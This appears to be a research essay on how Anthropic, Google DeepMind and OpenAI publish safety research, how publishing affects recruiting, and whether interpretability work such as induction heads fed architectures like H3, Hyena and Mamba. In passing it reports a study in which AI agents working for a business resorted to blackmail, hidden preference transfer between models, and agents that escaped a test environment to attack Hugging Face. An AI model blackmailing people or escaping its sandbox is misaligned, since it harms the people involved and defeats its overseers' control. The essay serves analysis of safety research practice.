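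Resources also affect how many papers a team publishes. ITdaily reports that DeepMind's Gemini teams had more resources than its research teams. A safety team with little computing power might publish few papers because it finished few experiments, even if nobody blocked its papers.

A company could clear up much of this without revealing any research by publishing the number of papers each team submitted for approval, the number refused and the typical wait. It would also need to report how many projects it had marked as internal, since the refusal rate could be low simply because researchers don't submit papers they expect to be refused.

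### How the three companies compare

| Question | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May it appear? | Safety work usually does; capabilities work generally doesn't, by stated policy | Safety work often does, but less often when it concerns Gemini's safeguards; competitive work faces stricter review | The company expected to share more safety work and to publish less overall, and decides case by case |
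| How soon? | No sign of long delays to safety papers | Up to six months for "strategic" papers; unclear how often this affects safety | Little evidence either way |
| How much detail? | Enough for outsiders to repeat some interpretability work | Most for general methods, least for Gemini's own tests and safeguards | Little evidence either way |

The evidence suggests that safety teams are more likely than capabilities teams to be allowed to publish a result, and it is strongest for Anthropic. The company's written policy, Carlini's understanding before he joined and its long run of interpretability papers all support this. DeepMind's safety teams probably have an advantage too, but a smaller one, and it may come more from the subjects they study than from any special permission. OpenAI's job advert for alignment science, which promises publication when results advance the wider field, is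 better evidence of its current practice than its Charter.

The evidence on publication timing is poor everywhere. DeepMind's AGI safety roadmap seems to have come out within about two months of Shah mentioning the draft, and Anthropic's workspace paper came out about a month after outsiders discussed a draft with one of its authors. Both were prominent papers that the companies wanted people to read, so they are a weak guide to the rest. Delay also affects safety and capabilities work differently. If Amodei is right that the cost of a given level of intelligence falls about fourfold every year, it halves in six months, so rivals will have found many comparable savings by the time a delayed paper on efficiency appears. If a company delays a paper on a new defence against jailbreaks, users of other companies' models go without that defence in the meantime.

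Safety and capabilities teams probably face the most similar limits when publishing details about their company's own products. Nanda could repeat part of Anthropic's workspace research on an open model, so that paper contained enough detail for a skilled outsider. But he told 80,000 Hours that some of the evaluations that matter for getting a safety technique into Gemini aren't public, and that outside researchers do better if they talk to people at the companies throughout a project. Insiders therefore share some of the missing detail in conversation, which helps researchers who already know somebody at DeepMind and gives the insiders no public credit.

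## Does publishing bring in alignment researchers?

The best recent figures on where AI researchers choose to work come from Zeki Data, a British company that tracks technical staff. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026), in Fortune, reports Zeki's analysis of 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies, based on public information compiled in August 2026. At Google DeepMind, the ratio of people joining to people leaving fell from about 12 to 1 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 to 1 in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's ratio in 2025 was 22 to 1.

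| Company | Arrivals per departure | Period | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 22 | 2025 | 152% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 | 2025 | 97% |
| Meta | 3 | 2025 | Not given |
| Google DeepMind | About 2 | Third quarter of 2026 | 27% |

Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, told Nolan that the fall coincided with DeepMind's tighter publication rules. Zeki's researchers think the rules may have made the lab less attractive to people who care about research. The five current and former DeepMind employees Nolan interviewed instead mentioned cash-heavy offers from companies like Meta and Microsoft, frustration at Google's position in the AI race, low morale, and the appeal of holding shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before a stock market listing.

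One former engineer, whose account was closer to Zeki's explanation, said that anyone who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab and then suddenly had to build products for Google. People who dislike that change may also dislike having to get papers approved, but letting them publish more wouldn't reverse the change.

The timing doesn't settle much either, because Nolan gives DeepMind's ratio for only two quarters, more than three years apart. In those years Google merged its two AI labs, shifted DeepMind's focus towards Gemini and tightened the rules on papers, while its rivals became much richer. Figures for every quarter would at least show whether the fall sped up once the stricter rules took effect.

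### Where alignment researchers fit into the figures

Zeki's figures cover research and engineering staff as a whole. Nolan's article compares people who joined and left DeepMind in language models, computer vision, robotics and machine learning for science, but it doesn't give figures for alignment or interpretability.

These groups are too small to noticeably affect the totals. Amodei guessed in 2024 that about 100 people worked on mechanistic interpretability. Even if all of them had worked at Zeki's ten companies, they would have made up only about half a percent of the people Zeki tracks. Neel Nanda said in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours that his interpretability team at DeepMind had about eight people. Doubling or eliminating that team would not have visibly changed the company's ratio.

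Some well-known moves to Anthropic had no obvious connection with alignment. According to Zeki, a quarter of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind over the previous 12 months went there. They included John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, and two other AlphaFold researchers. These three may have admired Anthropic's safety papers, but their field was protein structure.

Even a breakdown by field can mislead if it compares percentages rather than numbers of people. Zeki counts language models and multimodal systems (models that also handle images or sound) as a net loss for DeepMind, because 19.2% of the people who left specialised in them, compared with 15.6% of those who joined. But if DeepMind hired two people for every one who left, then for every 100 departures it would have lost about 19 of these specialists and hired about 31.

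### Why fast growth raises the ratio

A fast-growing company will have a high ratio of arrivals to departures even if its staff are no happier than anyone else's. Suppose two companies each start the year with 1,000 people and lose 100 of them. One grows by 27%, as DeepMind has, so it hires 270 people to grow and 100 to replace those who left, or 370 in total. The other grows by 152%, as Anthropic has, so it hires 1,620. The ratios are 3.7 and 16.2, although people left both companies at the same rate.

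In general, if a company grows by a fraction *g* in a year and loses a fraction *d* of the staff it started with, its ratio is

*R* = (*g* + *d*) / *d* = 1 + *g*/*d*

Rearranging this gives *d* = *g*/(*R* − 1), which estimates how often people leave. The result is about 7% for Anthropic (152% divided by 21) and about 21% for OpenAI (97% divided by 4.7). These estimates are crude, because the growth rates appear to be averages over several years and the ratios are for 2025 alone. But they suggest that Anthropic keeps its staff better than OpenAI, and that growth doesn't explain the whole gap.

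Growth also partly reflects how many people want to join, since a company can't hire 1,620 good people unless at least that many want to come. But it also depends on having the money to pay them, and it doesn't show whether they came for the papers or the shares. DeepMind may also have had fewer vacancies. In an interview recorded in December 2025, Rohin Shah told Wiblin that DeepMind was hiring less than Anthropic or OpenAI.

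An earlier set of figures is less sensitive to growth. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) describes a report by SignalFire, a venture capital firm, which found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to move the other way. For DeepMind the ratio was almost 11 to 1. SignalFire also found that Anthropic had kept 80% of the people it hired in the previous two years, compared with 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta.

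DeepMind had therefore kept its recent hires about as well as Anthropic, even though Nicholas Carlini says that getting papers approved there had been growing harder for several years. People who joined during that time may have known what to expect. DeepMind also reportedly held some researchers to contracts that barred them from joining a rival for six to twelve months, which may have kept a few from leaving.

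In SignalFire's account of why people like Anthropic, employees said the company welcomed intellectual debate and gave researchers autonomy, which are closely related to publishing. They also liked the flexible working and clear career paths.

### Fellowships that end in a paper

Safety fellowships offer more direct evidence, because they combine publishing with hiring. When Anthropic launched its Fellows Program, it planned for fellows to work with its researchers for six months without being employees, and aimed for each to finish as first or co-first author of a safety paper. The first group had 10 to 15 people, according to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*, and more than 80% of them produced papers.

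Some of the papers got a lot of attention. In one project, fellows found that a model that liked owls could pass on this preference to another model through lists of numbers, even after rigorous filtering. This worked only if both started from the same base model. Another project showed that AI agents working for a business might resort to blackmail.

Anthropic says on a later programme page that over 35% of past fellows joined the company full-time to work on AI safety, and that it has supported many more in doing full-time safety work elsewhere. This is an impressive result for a small programme, and the most direct evidence that a company can turn newcomers into safety staff while letting them publish.

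It is harder to tell how much the papers contributed. If 80 of 100 fellows write papers and 35 join Anthropic, all 35 might have written papers, or the 35 might include all 20 fellows without a paper and 15 with one. Anthropic could therefore have hired anywhere from 19% to 44% of the fellows with papers, and anywhere from none to all of those without.

The 35% depends on how many fellows Anthropic made offers to, as well as how many accepted. If it made offers to 36 of every 100 fellows, the programme is extremely good at persuading people to join. If it made offers to 70, half of them declined. Anthropic could settle this by publishing the number of offers.

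Besides a paper, fellows get a stipend that works out to about $200,000 a year, going by Built In's title, and Anthropic pays for about $15,000 of computing power a month for each of them. They also spend months with people who might later recommend them for a job. Any of these could be the main attraction.

The paper probably matters most to applicants who have never written one. In September 2026, the University of Southern California's engineering school told students they could apply without a doctorate, machine learning experience or published research (USC Viterbi, 2026). They mainly needed to program well in Python and care about reducing the dangers of advanced AI. Few other routes would give such applicants a safety paper within a few months.

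By then the programme had expanded beyond safety to include tracks in reinforcement learning and in the performance of machine-learning systems, both of which are close to what Anthropic has called capabilities research. Anthropic has more reason to keep capabilities results private, so if publishing is a large part of the appeal, the safety track should attract more applicants per place. A difference in applicants could also reflect the subjects themselves, since some people would choose safety even if they could never publish.

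### Papers as introductions

Papers also matter through training programmes outside the companies. Nanda has mentored about 50 people over four years, mainly through MATS, which pairs newcomers with established safety researchers. Wiblin, who interviewed him in 2025, thought seven of them were doing important work at frontier developers and several others had important roles in government or regulation. Arthur Conmy, one of Nanda's MATS alumni, was running DeepMind's applied interpretability team.

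Seven out of 50 is 14%, well below Anthropic's 35%, but the numbers aren't comparable. Some of Nanda's mentees may have been students or may have preferred to work elsewhere, whereas Anthropic counted people it had already selected for its own programme.

Nanda, who has only an undergraduate degree, told 80,000 Hours that a paper is "a portable credential". He said that if the research is good and people have time to notice, it doesn't matter much whether the author wrote it during a prestigious doctorate or while working alone. His advice explains how applicants' own papers help them get hired, but a company could use those papers without publishing anything itself, as long as applicants could publish elsewhere.

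The company's papers also help newcomers find researchers to contact. Nanda advises people who want help to email a paper's first author instead of the well-known last author, who is probably too busy to reply. He also said that people can show competence by asking a good question about a researcher's work or suggesting a sensible way to extend it. If a team kept its research internal, a newcomer could hardly write such an email and wouldn't know whom to send it to.

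Nanda himself was influenced more by people than by papers. He had read about AI safety as a teenager but did nothing about it for years. After he finished his degree, 80,000 Hours' advisers put him in touch with some established researchers, and he was struck that one had "a legible, high status job whose research makes sense to me". He then did three safety internships, none of which he greatly enjoyed, before Chris Olah offered him a job at Anthropic. There he fell in love with interpretability as about the fourth member of a team that had grown to more than 25 people by 2025.

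Publishing may have helped indirectly, since outsiders find it easier to respect a job when they can see its results. But Nanda credits the conversations and his enjoyment of the research. An 80,000 Hours interview is also likely to emphasize the role of careers advice.

### The reasons researchers give

Few alignment researchers have said publicly that they chose an employer because it let them publish. Carlini is the clearest example, and even he put Anthropic's large models and the chance to influence them first. When Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on aligning very powerful systems, left for Anthropic in 2024, he criticised OpenAI's priorities rather than its approach to publishing, saying it put "shiny products" ahead of safety.

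Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that, besides money, top researchers across AI say they care deeply about computing power, influence over what a company builds and freedom to follow their own technical approach. Publishing isn't on the list. Researchers who are free to choose their approach can often publish too, but not always. DeepMind's safety team, for example, chooses much of its own work and leaves a good deal of it unpublished.

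Access to models attracts academics too, although universities judge them largely on what they publish. *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (Hashim, 2026) lists economists and philosophers who had recently left universities for Google DeepMind and the Anthropic Institute, Anthropic's group for economics and policy. An entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times the typical salary of a professor in such fields, but Hashim thinks access may attract people even more than money. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who joined OpenAI, argued that nobody can see the newest AI without "going in".

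Computing power and access to unreleased models help explain why someone would leave a university for a frontier developer. They explain less well why that person would choose Anthropic over DeepMind, since both can offer them. Pay, mission and publication rules vary more between developers, so publishing could still sway someone with offers from two of them.

Of the reasons researchers give for joining a team, the quality of its members is the hardest to separate from the effect of publishing. Recruits who say they came for the people often learned how good those people were from their papers.

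Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that Anthropic had recruited thousands of candidates, and that many had joined because it was known for "some responsible or positive practice X". He didn't say what X was or how often it involved research. He also discussed the effects of publishing separately from those on hiring. He wrote that other companies could adopt safety techniques once Anthropic had published them, and that responsible practices would inspire the best talent. His earlier remark that interpretability draws people to Anthropic supports the recruitment argument more directly.

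### How far to trust what recruits say

Candidates who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to give the answer it hopes for. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that candidates have to fit Anthropic's culture, so they praise something it values. The company they turned down then gets a false idea of how much that matters in recruiting. He thinks the effects are usually good, but he doesn't love the practice.

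Amodei says he makes this request after a candidate has accepted, when there is less need to please. But the candidate has already been through the interviews by then, and Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop*, for Axios, that one of them is about culture. One applicant recalled the interviewer asking how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless. Others remembered a more general question about losing revenue for the sake of safety. One person wrote on Blind, a website where employees post anonymously, that they had admitted they wouldn't be happy to see the stock go to zero, and that the interviewer didn't seem to like the answer.

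Some candidates pay thousands of dollars for coaching before interviews with AI companies. Anyone that well prepared will know to talk about the mission, whether or not it is why they applied, so an interview does little to show which candidates really care about it.

Rival companies may have better evidence. At a conference in 2024, Amodei said that he asks recruits to write a document for the employer they turned down, listing their reasons for choosing Anthropic. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why*, quotes him as saying that after this has happened five times, the other company "gets really sick of it". If recruits do as he asks, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have many of these documents, and could count how many came from safety researchers and how many of those mentioned publishing. Politeness would still shape some of the answers, but they would be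 better evidence than Amodei's memory of them.

### The report that recruits come for the money

In August 2026 several outlets reported that Amodei was worried about the motives of Anthropic's newer staff. The story comes from a single sentence in the Axios article on talent wars, in which someone familiar with the matter said that Amodei had expressed concern about new people coming for the money rather than the mission. Mills repeated the claim three weeks later, again citing an unnamed source, who may have been the same person.

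Eastern Eye's *Why Dario Amodei went from leaving OpenAI over principles* included an explanation for the worry, that Anthropic's rapid growth and soaring valuation might attract the wrong people. That is plausible, but Axios had attributed only the worry itself to Amodei, and Eastern Eye noted that Anthropic hadn't commented publicly. The report is therefore weak evidence about what Amodei thinks, and it concerns new staff in general, most of whom are not alignment researchers.

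There is better evidence that money matters. In 2025 Meta made some researchers offers that could exceed $100 million in the first year, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). When several people left the start-up Thinking Machines in January 2026, a former OpenAI researcher in contact with its staff told Fortune (2026) that the departures had "more to do with money than otherwise". These people weren't joining safety teams, so their moves are a poor guide to what alignment researchers want, but the same companies compete for both groups.

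Some Anthropic employees reportedly turned down offers from Meta worth tens of millions, after Amodei had refused to join a bidding war. They may have felt they were making a sacrifice for the mission, but they also kept their Anthropic shares. Anthropic went public in November 2026, and Fore reports that the average employee's stake was worth more than $40 million at the initial price. A typical recent recruit probably had much less, since nearly 600 employees other than the founders had stakes of over $100 million. Even so, the decision to stay in 2025 doesn't show whether someone stayed because they believed in Anthropic or because they expected its value to rise.

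The listing could help separate these motives. New recruits can no longer get shares before the company goes public, which was one of the attractions DeepMind staff described to Nolan. If DeepMind's alignment researchers keep moving to Anthropic as often as before, early shares probably weren't their main reason. If fewer of them move, money becomes a more likely explanation, unless DeepMind has also relaxed its publication rules.

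### Safety staff who came for other jobs

Companies can also increase their safety staff by reassigning existing employees, without attracting new alignment researchers. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese report on Amodei's November essay, says that Anthropic had recently moved dozens of technical staff to safety and similar work, mainly from reinforcement learning, pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a model) and inference (running the finished model). Anthropic was moving over 100 more.

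Its first group of fellows had 10 to 15 people, so these transfers added far more staff in a few months than that group could have. Most of the people who transferred had presumably joined to do work that Anthropic generally keeps private, so the promise of publishing is unlikely to have drawn them. They may not all be doing alignment research, and some may need time to learn it. But Shah told Wiblin that the alignment research he favors, which fixes problems in current models and tries to anticipate problems in the next few, looks very similar to capabilities research. If he is right, good engineers from other teams should learn it fairly quickly.

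Transfers still depend on someone having recruited these people, and on experienced safety researchers deciding what they should work on. Publishing may matter more for attracting the experienced researchers, who are a smaller group. Anthropic also had to choose safety over other uses of its staff, and it did so while delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks. A company under more pressure to release products might not make the same choice.

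DeepMind's safety team now also needs people who can get known methods into Gemini. In an interview with Wiblin, Shah contrasted them with researchers who hope to find the best possible method and publish it. A company in this position could attract many applicants with its papers and still be short of the staff it most wants. It might do better to show engineers examples of safety work that reached users, if it could do so without revealing too much about its models.

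### If AI agents do more of the research

Some researchers told Axios that they might not be able to command such high pay for long, because AI systems may eventually do more of the work of developing new models. A paper benefits its author slowly, by helping them get later jobs. Someone who expects fewer such jobs has good reason to take a higher-paying job now, even if they would otherwise have preferred a company that let them publish.

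The same thing could happen in alignment. In an August 2026 study, Claude agents mitigated alignment failures, work that companies have hired alignment researchers to do. Shah expects AI to speed up alignment research about as much as capabilities research, if companies are willing to devote the computing power to it. In December 2025 he thought there were still large differences between the two, which would shrink as AI systems got closer to doing research on their own. He also expected the first automated researchers to be expensive and inefficient, so companies would have reason to keep hiring people for a while.

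If AI agents become cheap enough, a company could get more alignment research by buying computing power, and would depend less on recruiting. Shah guessed in 2025 that extra staff would help his team about ten times as much as the same percentage increase in computing power, but that might then no longer be true. People who choose which failures to study and can tell when an agent's fix only appears to work could become more valuable, because each would direct more research.

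A fellow's first paper is currently fairly good evidence that they can run experiments and interpret the results. If agents had done most of that work, an employer would have to find out what the fellow contributed some other way, perhaps by working with them for a few months, as Anthropic already does.

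## Does published interpretability research help rivals build stronger models?

People who build stronger models can read published safety research as easily as recruits can. Researchers call any help it gives model builders a capabilities externality. For interpretability, the usual examples are Hungry Hungry Hippos (H3), a language model design from December 2022, and its successor, Hyena.

Anthropic's interpretability team published its main paper on induction heads in March 2022, according to the list on the Transformer Circuits Thread. The team explored the hypothesis that these components are the main mechanism behind in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from the text it is given. Nine months later, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) drew on that hypothesis in *Hungry Hungry Hippos* to design an alternative to the Transformer.

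### How H3 used the research on induction heads

A Transformer relies on attention, which compares each token (a word or part of one) with every earlier token. If the text gets twice as long, attention does about four times the work. A state space model reads the text in order and keeps a running summary instead. At step *i* it computes

*x*ᵢ = *Ax*ᵢ₋₁ + *Bu*ᵢ

*y*ᵢ = *Cx*ᵢ + *Du*ᵢ

where *u* is the incoming token, *x* the summary and *y* the output, and training sets the matrices *A*, *B*, *C* and *D*. For a text of *N* tokens the work grows roughly as *N* log *N*. These models were cheap on long texts but worse than Transformers at language, and Fu and colleagues wanted to know why.

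"Hungry Hungry Hippos" tested small models on two toy tasks. In the induction task, a special marker appears once in the middle of a sequence and again at the end, and the model must produce whatever followed it the first time. In associative recall, the model reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", then sees "a" again and should answer 2. Anthropic's team had argued that the ability to solve variants of these tasks accounts for most in-context learning in Transformers.

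Two existing state space models did badly. Fu and colleagues concluded that they couldn't remember what came after a particular event, or compare tokens far apart in the text. H3 adds both abilities:

output = *Q* ⊙ SSM₂(SSM₁(*K*) ⊙ *V*)

Here *Q*, *K* and *V* are three learned versions of the input, as in attention, SSM₁ and SSM₂ are state space models, and ⊙ multiplies element by element. Suppose the text contains the pair "a 3". SSM₁ keeps the last few tokens, so at the 3, the inner multiplication lets the 3 through because "a" came just before. SSM₂ stores the 3 for the rest of the text. When "a" appears again, the outer multiplication releases the 3.

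| Model | Induction task | Associative recall | Perplexity on web text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random guessing | 5.0% | 25.0% | – |
| S4D | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 |

Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model has for the next token, so lower is better. The task scores come from two-layer models, and the perplexities come from twelve-layer models with about 125 million parameters.

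Interpretability clearly influenced H3's design, because the researchers built it to pass tests they associated with Anthropic's paper. But the interpretability work may not have been necessary. Fu and colleagues trace one of the two tests, the recall task, to a 2016 paper on neural network memory, published long before anyone had described an induction head.

The new layer also contributed less to the paper's best models than the table suggests. When the researchers put two ordinary attention layers into H3, its perplexity fell to 19.6, better than the Transformer's. But Gated State Spaces, which had done barely better than guessing on the induction task, reached 19.8 with the same two layers. H3's advantage over Gated State Spaces was 3.0 points without attention and only 0.2 with it. The researchers scaled the hybrid up to 2.7 billion parameters, when GPT-3 was already about 65 times larger.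 The hybrid generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a Transformer of similar size because of the state space mathematics and some clever programming for graphics chips, not because of induction heads.

### Hyena and what followed

Some of the same researchers soon generalised H3. Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023), in *Hyena Hierarchy*, alternated two operations as many times as they liked. One blends each position with everything before it through a learned filter *h*, and the other multiplies the result by a projection *x* of the input:

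*z*ⁿ⁺¹ = *x*ⁿ · (*h*ⁿ ∗ *z*ⁿ)

H3 is a version of Hyena with two rounds and a particular kind of filter. At 335 million parameters, Hyena matched a Transformer's perplexity with 20% less training compute, and on texts of 64,000 tokens it ran about 100 times faster than well-optimised attention.

Poli and colleagues openly drew on interpretability research. They took their test tasks from it and cited it as evidence that attention uses only a small part of its capacity on language, which was one of their reasons for seeking an alternative that needed less compute. In their acknowledgments, they also thanked researchers who had studied grokking, including Nanda. Nanda had written in Hobbhahn and Chan's post that he would be surprised if his grokking work were directly useful for capabilities. He may still be right, since an acknowledgment doesn't show that Hyena's designers used any particular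 finding.

Neither H3 nor Hyena replaced the Transformer. When other researchers later compared architectures on associative recall, both failed, although H3 had scored 99.8% on its designers' own version of the task. Transformers and a newer design called Based succeeded. To learn why, the researchers intervened on the models' internals and found that the successful models used induction heads. Anyone building a new architecture could use that diagnosis, so interpretability tools may help capabilities research more by explaining failures than by inspiring designs.

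A related design, Mamba, did better. Tri Dao, who had co-led the work on H3, published it with Albert Gu in December 2023. They too named interpretability as one of their inspirations. One reader estimated from their charts that Mamba matched a good open Transformer for the same training compute, while H3 needed about twice as much and Hyena about five times as much. By late 2025 IBM and Nvidia had released open models that combine Mamba layers with some attention, so this line of research reached commercial products.

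Lawrence Chan had argued with Nanda that such advances were extremely unlikely to improve frontier models, but he thought this argument was substantially weaker after reading the Mamba paper. He called this line of work the strongest evidence that mechanistic interpretability has concrete effects on capabilities, though he doubted that it deserved much of the credit, because researchers had studied models on toy tasks well before. Another commenter could imagine state space models reaching the same stage without interpretability research, and pointed out that "inspired by" doesn't specify how much the research contributed.

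### How much the cases prove

*Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a 2023 post, brought H3 to many alignment researchers' attention. Its author doubted that H3 or Hyena would bring powerful AI much closer or become the leading design, but took the danger more seriously because the case showed that understanding systems better can lead to stronger ones. The author thought this was a strong argument against publishing most good interpretability research, but also thought that keeping it private would have serious downsides, and was unsure whether publishing was worth the risk. The post suggested learning from the military, which shares research among its own scientists without making it public. The author thought alignment researchers could manage with looser rules, since nobody was trying as hard to steal their work.

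Chan replied that H3 shouldn't change anyone's mind much, because earlier capabilities papers had also credited interpretability and, as far as he knew, none of their advances were still used in the strongest models. But, as in his post with Hobbhahn, he didn't think the lack of harm so far proved much.

If one interpretability paper in a thousand led to a lasting gain in capabilities, there would still be about an 82% chance (0.999²⁰⁰) that 200 papers produced no such gain. Seeing no gains from 200 papers is therefore only weak evidence that the true rate is zero rather than one in a thousand.

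Others defended interpretability more strongly. In a forum argument from the same period, one participant claimed that transparency research had "pretty much zero capabilities externalities" and challenged a critic to name one leading advance that it had decisively influenced. The critic named Hyena, then a promising paper rather than a leading model. The defender wanted researchers to settle such questions by measuring whether a method raises safety scores, general ability or both. That works for methods that change a model, and would catch, for example, the small gain in general knowledge that Irpan and his co-authors found with one of their training methods. But it would have missed the effect of the induction heads paper, which did not improve any of Anthropic's models and affected capabilities only when someone else read it.

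A commenter on the case study thought the papers that used interpretability to improve capabilities were better and far more numerous than those that used it for alignment. The only new alignment method the commenter could name was steering a model's behavior by adding patterns to its activations. Others suggested a similar technique that grew out of research on a model trained to play the board game Othello, and methods for editing facts stored in a model. The commenter blamed the weaker alignment record on unfocused research, and advised people to study models' values rather than how Transformers work in general. Someone replied that researchers who want to understand whole models don't expect to fix particular problems yet, so it's unfair to judge them by whether they have.

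Another reply questioned whether a new insight always helps more with the easier problem. Capabilities may be easier to improve because there are many ways to do it, in which case one more adds little. If hardly anyone has a workable approach to alignment, a single good one could help enormously. The history of H3 partly supports the point about capabilities. Several groups were already working on more efficient replacements for attention, some with help from interpretability and some without, and H3 was soon one of many.

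The public record can show that published interpretability research sometimes helps people outside frontier companies, but it provides much less evidence about whether the research helps the rivals that a company would worry about. Academics designed H3 and Hyena and said where their ideas came from. A frontier developer that improved its next model after reading one of Anthropic's papers would have no reason to announce it, and these companies keep most such work secret.

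### Potts and the recruiting pitch

In August 2025, the Stanford researcher Christopher Potts wrote *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* to answer people who think the field is useless. It lists improvements that came out of interpretability research, including the H3 and Based architectures, better ways to steer language models, and better vision models. The earliest is from 2013, when two researchers used a method for explaining image classifiers to find one that set a new record.

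Potts also pointed to positional encodings, the signals that give a Transformer the order of its tokens. Early versions assigned each position a fixed code. Researchers studied the problems with these codes and developed schemes that made today's very long inputs possible. Potts doubts that more computing power alone would have been enough.

His examples from the study of attention are closer to current practice. Researchers found that many models attend heavily to the first few tokens of a text, regardless of their content. Keeping these "attention sinks" in memory while discarding other old tokens lets a model process very long texts without breaking down. In 2025 Alibaba's Qwen team reported that adding a small learned gate to attention's output removed the sinks, made training more stable and helped with long texts. Alibaba used the gate in a released model.

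These gains are real, but many came from people who were trying to make models better. His list is therefore good evidence that understanding models helps improve them, but weaker evidence that a safety team's papers do. Among his examples, H3 and Based are the ones clearly linked to research by Anthropic's interpretability team.

Potts was much less positive about safety, where he couldn't point to a success. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed it from the model's behavior, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt. As far as is publicly known, nobody used interpretability to find the cause.

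He also wanted to "recruit even more of my smartest colleagues into this area", and suggested that interpretability researchers could do this by producing more concrete improvements to models and relying less on AI safety as a justification. This might well work, but a team that tells applicants its research improves models gives up the easiest defence of publishing, which is that the research does nothing for capabilities.

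Companies face a milder version of the problem. The explanations Amodei hopes to offer customers wouldn't necessarily make a model more capable. A company could claim without contradiction that its research makes models easier to trust but hardly any cheaper to train. It would need to specify which of these it means by "practical value", and companies seldom do so in job adverts.

### Publishing part of a result

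A company doesn't have to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Hobbhahn and Chan recommended differential publishing, which means choosing the audience for each result by its risk. They described four levels, from the smallest readership to the largest:

1. A private document that goes to a few trusted people.
2. A post on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, where the proportion of readers who care about alignment is probably the highest of any public place.
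3. A preprint on arXiv, which is the minimum for recognition from academics.
4. A paper at a major conference.

They considered new evidence for a known kind of finding very safe to share, and methods for detecting things inside a model fairly safe. They worried most about basic insights into how networks work, because these might change how people design or train models. Research can also spread beyond the forum where it was posted. After a Twitter thread about Nanda's grokking work spread widely, many academics who would never have visited the forum read the work.

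H3 shows how hard it is to sort results this way. Its designers needed the induction heads paper mostly for its argument about which skills matter and for toy tasks that a two-layer model can attempt. A reviewer looking for dangerous details would probably have approved both.

Anthropic has its own version of this process. Olah wrote that the company doesn't regard any area of research as automatically safe to publish. It weighs each release's expected safety benefit against the risk of speeding up capabilities, and sends difficult cases to a formal review. He thought it would be irresponsible to discuss in detail what the company considers safe. That is reasonable for someone who takes the danger seriously, but it leaves applicants who know about the review unable to predict how it would affect their own papers.

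Companies now hold back parts of their results in at least four ways, and each costs authors and readers something different.

A company can show a draft to a few chosen outsiders, as Anthropic did with its workspace paper, apparently to get comments rather than to limit risk. The authors lose nothing if the paper comes out soon afterwards. If the company never publishes the work, they can't cite it or show it to most employers, and only people the company chose can check it.

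Researchers can also run their experiments on small or open models, as Anthropic's fellows mostly do. They get full credit, and anyone with the skill and computing power can repeat the work, but readers can't be sure the result holds for the company's strongest model. This method protects details of a company's products, but it does less to limit help to capabilities researchers, since ideas from a small model can improve a large one.

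Leaving out detail hurts readers more than researchers. Readers of DeepMind's partly published work on misuse probes, for example, can judge whether the idea makes sense but can't confirm that it works as well as reported. The researchers still have papers with their names on them that a prospective employer can read, though they may lose citations because people are less likely to build on a method if they have to rediscover half of it. In interpretability, if a company also omits training details, readers may not know whether a finding applies to language models in general or reflects one unusual choice by the developer.

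A delay, such as DeepMind's reported embargo, puts most of the burden on the authors. Another team may publish the same idea first, and a researcher who applies for a job during those months can't show the work. The staged release of Gemini 3 Pro's persuasion results shifted more of the burden to readers.

Only delaying publication and restricting circulation do much to keep research from helping rivals build stronger models, and delay just postpones that help. The other two methods mainly protect the company's own products.

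### Weaknesses in a company's own models

A paper about how to make a model misbehave could instead help attackers, who don't need to train a model and may act within days. Responsible disclosure suits such findings because the harm tends to shrink once the developer fixes the weakness, whereas a better architecture stays useful to everyone who knows about it.

Other developers need to know what kind of weakness exists and how to test for it, while an attacker mostly needs instructions that work on a particular product. A company can often publish the weakness and the test but leave out the instructions. Readers then can't reproduce the attack, but they can still evaluate the defence if the paper shows how it performed. When the same weakness affects several companies' models, the company that finds it may also need to warn its rivals privately, because fixing only its own product would leave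 their users exposed.

This became a more practical problem after the incidents of summer 2026. In its August report on its agents' attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had to explain how the agents got out of their test environment without helping someone repeat it. Since then, Anthropic and OpenAI have been negotiating terms for outside evaluators to work in their offices.

These evaluators could make partial publication easier to trust by examining the numbers a company left out of a safety paper and publishing a judgment on whether they support the paper's conclusion. The evaluators would need to be free to publish an unfavorable judgment, so the companies' demands for control over evaluators' reports matter for safety papers as well.
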